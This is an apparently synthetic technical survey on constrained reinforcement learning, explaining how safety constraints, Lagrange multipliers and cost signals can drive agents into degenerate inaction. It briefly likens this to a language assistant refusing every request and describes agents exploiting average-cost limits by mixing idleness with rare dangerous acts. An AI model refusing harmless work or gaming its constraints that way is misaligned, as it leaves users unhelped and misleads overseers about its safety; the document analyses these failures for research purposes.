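# Degenerate conservative policies as a diagnostic of misspecified safety constraints

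## What collapse into inaction is, and how safety constraints are imposed

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earned more reward. When some mistakes are unacceptable, engineers add a safety constraint, a rule about what the agent must avoid while pursuing reward. Agents sometimes satisfy such a rule by giving up on the task. For example, a robot can avoid hitting people by never moving, and an assistant can avoid giving dangerous answers by answering no questions. A *degenerate conservative policy* is a way of behaving that meets the safety constraint but achieves almost none of the task. *Collapse* is the process by which an agent comes to behave this way. Collapse sometimes happens because the constraint was badly written, but other faults can also cause it, and it occasionally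 happens when nothing is at fault.

Island Navigation, a small puzzle from the suite of test environments introduced in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), provides a simple example of collapse into inaction. A robot on an island of square cells can step left, right, up or down, and has to reach a goal cell. Stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode (one complete run of the task). In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard learning agent on four versions of the island, with a reward at the goal and a heavy penalty for water. The agent explored for a while, then settled into moving back and forth between two or three cells near its start until a hundred-step cutoff ended the run. It has no "stay" action, so this is about as close to standing still as it can get.

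The robot did not need to do this to stay out of the water, because it could have reached the goal by a dry route.

### The constrained problem

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in every situation, or state. The *return* is the total task reward the agent collects in an episode. The *cost* is a separate total that counts unsafe events (for example, one unit for each step into water), and the *cost limit* is the highest cost the constraint allows. The *cost signal* is the cost the agent receives at each step.

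The standard way to put these together is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. In the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give it, with a single kind of cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

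Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at step t, and d is the cost limit. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later steps count for less. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over all the runs the policy might produce. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit, and a policy that stays within all of them is *feasible*.

On the island with d = 0, shuttling and walking to the goal both satisfy the constraint. But the solution of the CMDP is the feasible policy with the highest return, so shuttling is a wrong answer.

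A constraint is *binding* when the agent uses up its whole cost limit and *slack* when some of it remains. A common limit in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, is 25 (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025, *SB-TRPO*). If an agent scores nothing there at a cost of 25, the constraint is binding, but if it scores nothing at a cost of 2, the constraint is slack and the agent is leaving most of its limit unused.

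The constraint applies to an average, so keeping expected cost within d does not guarantee that every run stays within d, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) also describe a probabilistic constraint, which requires total cost to stay within the limit with at least a chosen probability, and instantaneous constraints, which apply at each step instead of to the sum.

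### Four ways of imposing caution

The inequality does nothing by itself. Engineers have to turn it into something that changes what the agent does.

The crudest method is a fixed penalty. The engineer picks a weight λ in advance and subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. Mani and colleagues discouraged their island agent from entering the water this way, so that agent never worked under a cost limit. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 50 points, staying near the start is worth nothing, and the walk carries a one-in-ten risk of falling in. Setting out is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × λ, which is positive only while λ is below 450. Above that figure, staying near the start is the best policy, although nobody chose that outcome. *SafeDojo* (2026), which proposes a training method for robot-control models, raises the opposite objection to fixed penalties: a run that earns a lot of reward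 can still score well overall after exceeding the intended cost budget.

An adjusted *Lagrange multiplier* uses the same subtraction, but the weight on cost changes during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the multiplier grows when the policy exceeds its cost limit, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour. The multiplier shrinks again when cost falls below the limit. The advantage is that the engineer sets the limit and the training procedure sets the multiplier. In theory, there is a multiplier value for which the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this value is hard to find in practice, and that too high a multiplier gives overly conservative policies with poor returns.

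A *safety filter* can constrain an agent's actions at run time without changing its training. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that keeps the system inside a safe region, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed action when the monitor flags it. Some filters switch entirely to the fallback at the edge of the safe region. Others compute the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which usually interferes less with the task. The definition doesn't require the fallback to make progress, so if the fallback is to stop and the monitor flags too many safe actions, the machine will stop often even if its policy is good.

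*Pessimism* means deliberately undervaluing actions that have few or no examples in the data. Designers use it for agents that learn only from stored data, because an estimate based on very little data can be far too optimistic and the agent cannot check it by trying the action. The same idea applies to danger as well as reward. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a component to deliberately overestimate the probability of failure, so that the agent errs on the side of caution while exploring. If the data hardly cover the useful actions, pessimism may leave the agent with very few actions that look worth taking.

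### The forms collapse takes

The simplest form of collapse into inaction is standing still. Mani and colleagues describe a simulated hand whose task was to turn a pen without dropping it. Under a very tight cost limit, it learned not to move. This is a *corner policy*, a policy at an extreme of the available trade-offs, with no cost and no return.

An agent that oscillates, as on the island, gets no further than one that stands still, but a measure of activity such as distance travelled would not detect this. A badly written reward can produce much the same movement without any caution. In another of Leike and colleagues' environments, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters a marked tile in the right direction, so it can collect points by going back and forth over one tile without ever completing a lap.

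Some agents end the episode early. If every step carries a penalty and no worthwhile reward is within reach, stopping gives the highest total reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly: if rewards are never above zero and some action leads to certain termination, the agent takes such an action. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes one task where every step earns −1 and leaving at once is right, and another where every step earns +1 and leaving at once is a mistake. An algorithm that has wrongly learned to attach a negative reward to every state leaves in both. Whether an early exit is safe depends on the exit, since switching off and driving into a wall both end the episode.

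The equivalent for a language assistant is refusing every request, including harmless ones. This breaks no rule about harmful answers, but it helps nobody.

The form that is hardest to recognise mixes inaction with rare dangerous acts. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1, and the only way to do the task is a shortcut with a return of 100 and a cost of 10. An agent that does nothing 99% of the time and takes the shortcut 1% of the time has an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected return of 1. This policy is feasible, and if those are the only two options it is also optimal, because taking the shortcut more often would break the limit. *DOPE* (2021) notes that a CMDP, unlike an unconstrained problem, may have no optimal deterministic policy, so the best policy may have to randomise. Anyone who watched a few runs would usually see an idle agent and no dangerous acts. *SHAPO* (2026)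 examines the distribution of costs across episodes for a similar reason, since a low average can conceal a few very costly runs.

### Four explanations

When an agent has plainly collapsed into inaction, the constraint may be wrong. In Leike and colleagues' version of the island, the robot observes its distance to the nearest water, and that distance must stay above zero. If a nervous designer had instead required at least two cells, on an island where the only route to the goal runs along the shore, the rule would have forbidden a walk that the designer would have been happy to allow if shown it.

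The constraint may also be correct while the cost signal is wrong. The rule is still to keep out of the water, but the agent also incurs a cost for stepping on wet sand, or a learned estimate of danger is too high everywhere. The remedy is to correct the signal, since rewriting the rule would leave the error in place.

It is also possible that both are right and that a better feasible policy exists, but training did not find it. Mani and colleagues attribute their island agent's behaviour to this. Heavy penalties early in training led it to overestimate the risk of every cell, so it explored little and gathered little experience that could have corrected the estimate. Under the fixed penalty, such an overestimate can change the agent's decision. With a penalty of 100 and a true risk of one in ten, setting out is worth 35 points, but an agent that puts the risk at one in two values the same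 walk at −25 and stays home. Wagner and colleagues identify a different fault in the learner. They trace collapse into "trivially safe but task-ineffective regions" to algorithms that spend whole stretches of training reducing cost while ignoring the reward.

Finally, inaction may be correct because nothing better is permitted. If the goal is on a second island and d = 0, a robot that stays home has solved its CMDP. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), which studies limits on damage that must hold with probability one, shows that each decision problem has a minimum damage budget below which no policy can meet the constraint. Tasks similarly have a minimum budget, and if no policy can do the task within the limit, more training will not produce one. A *witness policy*, a known policy that meets the constraint and does the task, rules out this explanation, as the dry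 route does for the original island.

These explanations can be true at the same time. Under the two-cell rule, for example, staying home is the correct solution to the problem as written, but the constraint is still wrong.

### Restrictive and misspecified

A constraint is *restrictive* if tightening it greatly reduces return. Spoor and colleagues define this precisely using the curve of best achievable return against allowed cost: the constraint is restrictive if the curve is steep at the chosen limit. The same task can have a steep curve at one limit and a flat one at another. The slope depends only on the task and the limit, so one can estimate it without knowing why anybody chose that limit.

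A *misspecified* constraint forbids conduct its designer would accept, or permits conduct the designer would reject. A curve of return against cost cannot show whether a constraint is misspecified, because that depends on what the designer intended. A cost bound of zero may ruin reward performance, as Gu and colleagues caution. But a designer whose robot works beside people might see the ruined performance and still keep the limit because they intended zero collisions, in which case the constraint is restrictive but correctly specified.

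A constraint can also be misspecified because it allows too much, which is easier to overlook. Wagner and colleagues argue that when any cost at all means a catastrophe, a positive limit on expected cost is misaligned with the real aim because it explicitly allows some catastrophes. (They accept positive limits for things like wear or battery use.) An agent under such a limit may do its task very well and never collapse into inaction, even though the constraint is misspecified. So collapse can at best reveal constraints that forbid too much, and its absence is no evidence that a constraint forbids enough.

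Leike and colleagues could separate the two questions cleanly because they wrote both the reward that the agent sees in each environment and a hidden performance function that scores what the designers actually want. They call it a specification problem when the two differ and a robustness problem when they agree. They class the island environment as a robustness problem. An agent that does nothing is safe in these environments, but the hidden function may still score it lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Outside a toy environment, as they point out, the performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and even the designer cannot consult it directly. The practical substitute is to show the designer specific examples of what the constraint forbids and ask whether they would have been acceptable.

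## What optimization theory predicts

Optimization theory describes the best policy for a given reward, cost and limit. Comparing an agent that does almost nothing with that description narrows down what went wrong, because some kinds of inaction cannot be optimal for the problem the engineer posed.

Suppose a robot has three options in each episode. Staying where it is earns a return of 0 at a cost of 0, a detour to the goal earns 6 at a cost of 1, and a shortcut earns 10 at a cost of 5. The cost limit is 1, which rules out the shortcut and makes the detour the best of the three. Mixing the options doesn't help here. If the robot took the shortcut in one episode out of five and stayed put in the rest, its average cost would be 1 and its average return only 2.

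### A price on cost

The *Lagrangian* turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. It charges the agent a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit, and credits the agent at the same rate for each unit below it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The term λd is the same for every policy, so the ranking at a given price depends only on return minus λ times cost:

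| Multiplier | Stay | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −5 |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | −30 |

The detour beats the shortcut when 6 − λ is greater than 10 − 5λ, that is, when λ is above 1. It beats staying when λ is below 6. A learner that maximises reward minus λ times cost will therefore pick the right policy when λ is between 1 and 6, without being given the limit.

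To find such a price, training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues give the standard adjustment, which in the notation used here is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big\}.$$

The step size η sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The maximum keeps the multiplier from falling below zero, since a negative multiplier would reward the agent for unsafe behavior. The expected cost is not known exactly during training, so *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses the cost of the episode that has just ended.

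Suppose the step size is 0.035, the multiplier starts at zero, and the learner always finds the best policy for the current multiplier. The robot starts with the shortcut, and each update adds 0.035 × (5 − 1) = 0.14 to the multiplier. After eight updates the multiplier is 1.12 and the robot switches to the detour. The detour exactly meets the limit, so the multiplier stops changing and the robot never comes close to freezing.

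### Why a suitable price exists

For each λ, let D(λ) be the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies. D(λ) is never below the best feasible return, because the Lagrangian of a feasible policy is its return plus λ times any unused part of the constraint limit. The minimum of D is therefore the tightest upper bound of this kind on the best feasible return, and the *duality gap* is the difference between the two. In the example, D(λ) is 10 − 4λ for λ up to 1, 6 for λ from 1 to 6, and λ after that. Its minimum is 6, which is the return of the detour, so the gap is zero.

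Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. This is not obvious because the problem isn't convex, since averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not usually give the average of their returns. The proof instead describes a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in those frequencies, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are exactly their average. It follows that the best achievable return is a concave function of the cost limit, so each extra unit of limit raises that return by no more than the previous unit did.

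The optimal multiplier is the slope of that curve at the chosen limit, which Spoor and colleagues also use to judge how restrictive a constraint is. In the example, the slope is 6 between staying and the detour, and 1 between the detour and the shortcut. A limit of 1 falls on the corner where these two segments meet, which is why a range of multipliers works.

*Strict feasibility*, or Slater's condition, requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. The condition also caps the optimal multiplier λ. If a policy's cost is below the limit by a margin m, its Lagrangian value at λ is its return plus λm, which cannot exceed the best feasible return. So λ is at most the difference between the two returns, divided by m. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) relies on this bound, which for the robot is (6 − 0)/1 = 6. Here the margin comes from the policy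 of staying put, so the guarantee holds because of the behaviour that engineers hope to avoid.

Tight limits leave small margins, which make learning harder. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses the largest available margin as a measure of a problem's difficulty. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, halving the margin doubles the bounds on both lost return and constraint violation during learning.

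### When the best policy is a mixture

If the robot's limit is lowered to 0.5, neither the detour nor the shortcut is feasible on its own. The best policy takes the detour in half of the episodes and stays put in the other half, for a return of 3. The slope of the curve at this limit is 6, so the correct multiplier is 6. With that multiplier, staying put, taking the detour and every mixture of the two score zero. The penalized score therefore doesn't distinguish the best policy from one that always stays put.

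Such ties are common. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that whenever only a randomised policy solves a CMDP, several policies must tie at the optimal multiplier. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in room 1 and a third in room 2, and should otherwise be in room 0 as much as possible. Tossing a fair coin between the two moves available in each room solves the problem. The multipliers act as bonuses for time spent in rooms 1 and 2, and no pair of bonuses singles out this solution. If both bonuses are below 1, the best response is to be in room 0 as often as the available moves allow. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the best response is to stay in that room forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy ties.

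A zero duality gap thus guarantees that the method finds the right value, but it may not find the right policy. The three-room example contradicts the claim by Girstl and colleagues that, because the gap is zero, the method is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy with unlimited data. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that some of the policies that tie at the optimal multiplier may be infeasible. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) likewise states that solving the problem with one fixed multiplier is generally not the same as solving the constrained problem.

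In training, the multiplier for the half-and-half problem hovers around 6. When it is just below 6, the robot takes the detour and exceeds its limit, so the multiplier rises. When it is just above 6, the robot stays put and the multiplier falls. The behaviour is right when averaged over many updates. But an engineer who stops the run at an arbitrary moment has about an even chance of saving a policy under which the robot never moves, even though the constraint and the cost signal are correct and the robot has explored adequately.

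The standard guarantees do not rule this out. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that they cover a mixture policy, which draws at random from all the policies that training passed through. Using the mixture requires storing all of those policies, and any one of them may violate the constraint badly. The paper's own method provides a guarantee about the final policy, the "last iterate". It adds a small bonus for randomness, called entropy, and slightly shrinks the multiplier at each update. The bonus breaks the ties. With a bonus of weight 1, the robot would choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. When the multiplier is 6, the scores are 0, 0 and −20, so the robot would stay half the time, take the detour half the time, and almost never take the shortcut. This single policy has the right cost, so the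 multiplier can settle.

Lu and colleagues prove that, given a good starting policy, the final policy comes within ε of the optimum after a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Halving the error therefore takes about eleven times as many updates. Unlike many earlier results of this kind, theirs does not assume that an episode could begin in any state, which is rarely true.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead propose feeding the multiplier to the policy as an extra input and updating it even after training, so that it tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. The agent then meets the constraints on average over the long run, although it may be doing only one thing at any given moment.

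Average cost can also make a learner look safer than it is. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes "soft" violation, in which episodes below the cost limit offset episodes above it, from "hard" violation, in which they don't. With a limit of 1 per episode, a robot that takes the shortcut once and then stays put for four episodes has a total cost of 5 over the five episodes, so its soft violation is zero. Its hard violation grows by 4 every time it repeats the cycle. An agent can therefore meet a guarantee on soft violation by idling for a few episodes after each dangerous one.

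### What an unused cost limit means

At the optimum of a CMDP with a finite optimal multiplier, the multiplier times the unused part of the limit is zero, a condition called *complementary slackness*. The multiplier can therefore be positive only if the constraint is binding. When the constraint is slack, the multiplier is zero and the best policy is the one with the highest return. So an agent that stands still with some of its limit left over is at the optimum only if standing still would also be best without the constraint.

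The same conclusion follows without multipliers. Suppose the frozen robot, whose cost limit is 1, instead chooses at random at the start of each episode and takes the shortcut with probability 0.1. Its average cost rises from 0 to 0.5, which is still allowed, and its average return rises from 0 to 1. Any policy with a higher return than inaction would also work, whatever its cost, if the robot used it rarely enough. If such a policy exists, the frozen robot's policy was not optimal.

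The exception is when the reward itself favours inaction. If each trip used energy worth 12 points, the detour would return −6 and the shortcut −2, so staying put would be correct with or without a constraint. The reward would then be the place to look for a mistake.

The argument gives no information when the limit is exactly zero. Cost cannot be negative, so every feasible policy has a cost of exactly zero, which is the limit. The constraint therefore binds for the robot that stays put, but it would also bind for a robot that had a perfectly safe route to the goal, like the dry route on the island. Flipping the coin doesn't help either. As *AutoCost* (2023) notes, meeting a zero limit on expected cost is equivalent to being safe in every state, so any chance of a costly trip breaks the limit. Showing that a frozen agent could do better here requires a witness policy.

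A zero limit also removes strict feasibility, so the optimal multiplier no longer has an upper bound. For the three-policy robot, every multiplier from 6 upwards is optimal. The duality gap is still zero. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) similarly proves a zero gap for long-run average problems without assuming strict feasibility, and uses the condition only to bound the multiplier. Learning is still possible in principle. Stradi, Chiefari and Marchesi (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, give an algorithm that needs no strictly feasible policy when the constraints come from a fixed but unknown distribution. Its lost return and its violation grow only with roughly the square root of the length of training, even when later caution cannot offset early violations in the measure used.

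The argument also fails when the limit applies to every run instead of to the average. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, going left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left until it has used up the damage budget, then goes right. A policy without memory cannot do this, because any fixed nonzero probability of going left will exceed the budget in some runs. The only feasible policy without memory goes right immediately, which earns the least possible return and leaves the whole budget unused. Letting the agent see how much of its budget remains fixes this without changing the limit.

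### One cost recorded wrongly

If the limit is again 1 but a faulty sensor records the cost of the detour as 4 instead of 1, the detour earns 1.5 per unit of recorded cost and the shortcut earns 2. The robot's best policy is then to stay put in 80% of episodes and take the shortcut in the other 20%, for a return of 2. No penalty per unit of recorded cost makes the detour the best choice, because the detour beats the shortcut only when the penalty is above 4 and beats staying put only when it is below 1.5.

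The true cost of this policy is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as the detour's. The sensor error has removed two-thirds of the return without making the robot any safer on average. Because the robot uses its full limit, checking for unused limit would not reveal the problem.

With a smaller error, such as a recorded cost of 2, the robot would take the detour in half of the episodes, with a return of 3 and a true cost of 0.5. As the recorded cost rises towards 3, the robot goes out less often and its true cost falls to about a third. Past 3, it switches to the shortcut and its true cost jumps back to 1. Overstating a danger can therefore make an agent idler and safer up to a point, and idler but more dangerous beyond it, depending on its other options.

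Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object to limits on expected cost because such limits permit such mixtures of idleness and rare danger. Their method allows constraints that penalise only the part of each run's cost that exceeds the budget. They compared the two kinds of constraint on a simulated car that drives to a goal. With the limit on expected cost, the mean cost was slightly below the budget, but single runs often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than twice the budget. With the penalty on excess cost, the expected excess was almost zero and the loss of return was fairly small.

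If every trip in the robot example incurred exactly its stated cost, a rule that allowed no excess would forbid the shortcut. The robot would still take the detour if its sensor were correct, but with the faulty sensor it would never leave, and anyone watching could see that its policy had collapsed.

### A limit that no policy can meet

Suppose every policy incurs 2 extra units of cost, perhaps because the robot starts each episode in a spot that the sensor classifies as dangerous. The recorded costs become 2, 3 and 7, and no policy meets the limit of 1.

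The extra cost is the same for all three policies, so it does not change their ranking at a given multiplier, but it does raise the multiplier. Even when the robot stays put, its recorded cost is 1 above the limit, so every update adds at least 0.035 to the multiplier, which grows without bound. Starting from zero, the multiplier passes 6 after 76 updates, and from then on the robot stays put. Raising the detour's return from 6 to 600 only postpones this to about 8,600 updates, and no finite reward prevents it. In the terms of Paternain and colleagues, the lowest value of D is minus infinity.

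Such a robot's recorded cost stays above the limit and its multiplier keeps climbing, which distinguishes it from a robot with an unused limit. But this pattern alone does not prove that the constraint is wrong. The limit is too low for anything the robot can do if the 2 units of cost are real, but it may be fine if they come from the sensor. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces infeasibility to improper constraint design and imperfect policy solving. Imperfect solving is a third possible explanation, in which case a better policy might meet the constraint.

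*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) addresses what an agent that learns by copying demonstrations should do when its constraints really are impossible to satisfy. Its method ranks the constraints by priority. For convex problems, it provably converges to a solution that meets the high-priority constraints if possible, then minimizes the violation of the others, and only then matches the demonstrations. The test case is a toy car problem in which pedestrian safety and a limit on acceleration can conflict during emergency braking.

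Applying the same ordering to the robot would give a stable answer instead of a multiplier that keeps growing, but the answer would be no more useful. Staying put exceeds the limit by 1 and the detour exceeds it by 2, so staying put is still the policy closest to feasible.

### A multiplier that overshoots

Even when the constraint and the cost signal are correct, the multiplier can climb to 20 if the policy responds slowly to it. Each update adds 0.14 while the robot keeps taking the shortcut, so 143 updates are enough. With the multiplier at 20, the detour scores −14, and the robot stays put once the policy catches up. The cost is then 0 against a limit of 1, so each update subtracts 0.035. The multiplier takes 400 updates to fall back to 6, and staying put is the best response throughout that time.

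The multiplier falls more slowly than it rises because cost can exceed the limit by a large amount but can fall below it by no more than the limit itself. With a limit of 0.5, the same decrease would take 800 updates, and with a limit of zero, the multiplier would never decrease.

A slow response of this kind occurred in a simulation of the three-room problem by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The multiplier passed the point at which the policy should have switched after about 382,000 rounds of training, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000, and the delay let the multiplier grow larger than it would have with an immediate response. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) attributes the swings that result from such delays to the form of the update, which adds up past violations. Control engineers call this integral control, and it typically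 leaves the cost and the multiplier oscillating a quarter of a cycle out of step. The proposed remedy adds one term for the current violation and another for its rate of change, which damps the swings.

Another remedy is to cap the multiplier. *BCPPO* (2026) does this and stops adding up violations while the cap is in force, so that no backlog accumulates, but it offers no proof that training then converges. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* sets the cap at twice the highest possible return divided by the margin. If the robot's highest possible return is 10, the cap is 2 × 10/1 = 20, which is too high to shorten the 400-update freeze.

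An *exact penalty* avoids the problem because it penalizes only the expected cost above the limit and gives no credit for cost below it. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply one to each policy update in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and prove that the solution matches that of the constrained update as long as the penalty weight is at least the optimal multiplier. With a weight of 20, the robot's detour would score 6, staying would score 0 and the shortcut would score −70. An excessive weight would do no harm, because the detour never exceeds the limit. The freeze at a multiplier of 20 therefore comes from how the ordinary Lagrangian penalizes cost, not from the constraint itself.

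The robot may not recover even when the multiplier falls below 6. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that once the multiplier is below a certain threshold, a small enough step in the policy's parameters raises both return and cost while keeping the increase in cost within the unused margin. For a robot that chooses only between staying and the detour, the threshold is 6. But the size of the gradient depends on how often the robot still tries the detour. With the usual softmax policy, the gradient is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of trying the detour. It is about 250 times weaker at one try in a thousand than at one in two, and a robot that never tries the detour gathers no evidence that it is worth taking.

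A modest entropy bonus does little to prevent freezing. With the entropy weight of 1 used earlier, a multiplier of 20 would reduce the probability of the detour to less than one in a million. If the robot stays frozen, the multiplier reaches zero after another 172 updates. After that, the multiplier cannot be what keeps the robot still, so the cause must be its exploration or its learned estimates.

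### What changes with neural-network policies

The zero-gap theorem applies to optimization over all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any policy, with a bound proportional to the approximation error. They concede that most networks in use do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single distribution over actions.

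This matters for the unused-limit argument, which assumes the agent can mix policies. Suppose the robot's limit is 0.5 and its network can represent staying, the detour and the shortcut, but no mixture of them. Staying is then the only feasible policy, with a return of 0 and the whole limit unused. The minimum of D is still 3, so the gap is 3. The frozen agent is optimal within its policy class despite the unused limit, and a richer class would let it move without any change to the constraint.

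The convergence proof by Paternain and colleagues also assumes that, for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, the learner gets within a fixed distance of the best possible score. This assumption is most doubtful for frozen agents. When the multiplier is 3, a robot stuck on staying scores 0 when it could score 3, which widens the theorem's bound by 3. The recent results on final policies do not resolve this problem either. Lu and colleagues' results cover policies stored as tables and log-linear policies, a simple class in which the log-probability of an action is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of fixed features. Other results cover more general policies but require technical conditions, one of which fails even for log-linear policies.

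Paternain and colleagues tested both weaknesses on a grid where an agent had to cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter path used an unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. When the researchers solved for the best path exactly at each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single learning step at each value instead, the gap shrank more slowly and, as expected from the theory, only to a neighbourhood of zero, although the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. They then made the policy coarser by forcing it to treat blocks of neighbouring cells alike. The gap widened as the blocks grew, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

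## Experiments that vary the constraint

If an agent has stopped working because of a cost limit, raising the limit should get it working again. Several groups have tested this by training agents on one task under a range of limits and recording the return at each. In theory, the first units of allowed cost should increase the return most.

### The test bed

Most of these experiments use simulated robots from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which extends Safety Gym, OpenAI's earlier suite that began with three robots and three tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot drives to a series of goals, pushes a box to them, presses whichever button is highlighted, or moves around a circle. Depending on the task, it incurs cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches or moves a fragile vase, bumps into a pillar or a moving "gremlin", or crosses a boundary wall. In the velocity tasks,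 a legged robot earns more reward by running faster but incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

The usual limit of 25 applies to all of these tasks, even though a unit of cost means something different on each.

### Curves of return against cost

Spoor and colleagues ran the largest of these sweeps, on four navigation tasks and four velocity tasks. They first trained agents using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with 25 fixed Lagrange multipliers between 0.1 and 10. For each task, they plotted a curve with one point per multiplier, showing the average return and cost over the last 5% of training.

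They then picked two cost limits per task and compared three ways of meeting them: a fixed multiplier chosen from the curve to suit the limit, the standard adjusted multiplier, and the PID-controlled version, which adds a term for the current violation. With ten random seeds per configuration, the total came to 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

The slope of each curve shows how restrictive the limit is, and the curves had three shapes. On the circle task, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On the button task, the slope was roughly the same everywhere. On the task with the hopper, a one-legged robot, the curve was steep below 25, flatter from there to about 300, and steep again above that.

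The hopper's curve cannot be the best achievable one, because it is not concave. An agent that chose at random in each episode between a policy from the start of the flat stretch and one from well above 300 would beat the policies near 300. Spoor and colleagues suspect that some irregularities on this task come from smoothing across seeds whose results varied a lot. The curve shows what one learner achieved, which may be well below what the task allows.

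The table gives the highest average return among the three methods that met each limit on average, with the average cost in parentheses.

| Task | Limits | Tighter limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 43.4 (3.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 6.6 (9.1) | none met it |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 0.5 (7.8) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 0.6 (8.9) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,713 (347.5) |
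| Walker | 25 and 400 | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,400 (381.7) |
| Half-cheetah | 25 and 400 | 2,965 (16.8) | 4,089 (283.8) |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 3,332 (18.6) | 2,727 (323.5) |

Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 removed about 6% of the return on the circle task and about 90% on the button and push tasks. The hopper lost only 2% of its return when its limit fell from 400 to 25. The losses differ because the tasks differ in how much reward an agent can collect without incurring cost. On the circle task, the robot can stay inside the walls and still earn nearly all of the reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed that on most other navigation tasks, a larger cost limit lets the robot take a more direct path past the obstacles.

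Single runs often differed from these averages. The button agent with an average cost of 24.9 had a standard deviation of 8.4 across seeds, so some of its runs were probably well over the limit. On the goal task at a limit of 10, the PID-controlled multiplier had a return of 22.3, far more than the other two methods, but its cost was 27.5. A sweep that plotted return against the intended limit instead of the measured cost would make it look as if that limit did no harm to return.

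### Two low returns

At a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier gave the ant an average return of −2,602 at a cost of 0.5, while the PID-controlled multiplier reached 3,332 at a cost of 18.6. The PID-controlled policies are witness policies, so the speed limit cannot have caused the fixed multiplier's low return, though that result alone might suggest that the limit left the ant nothing useful to do.

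The failing ant used only a fiftieth of its limit, which supports the same conclusion. The standard deviation of its return was 6,697, which suggests that the fixed multiplier worked in some runs and failed badly in others. If about half the runs returned 3,300 and the other half returned close to −8,500, the average and spread would be roughly those observed. A robot that earns reward by moving forward should score near zero if it stands still, so the worst ants were probably doing something more harmful to their score than standing still.

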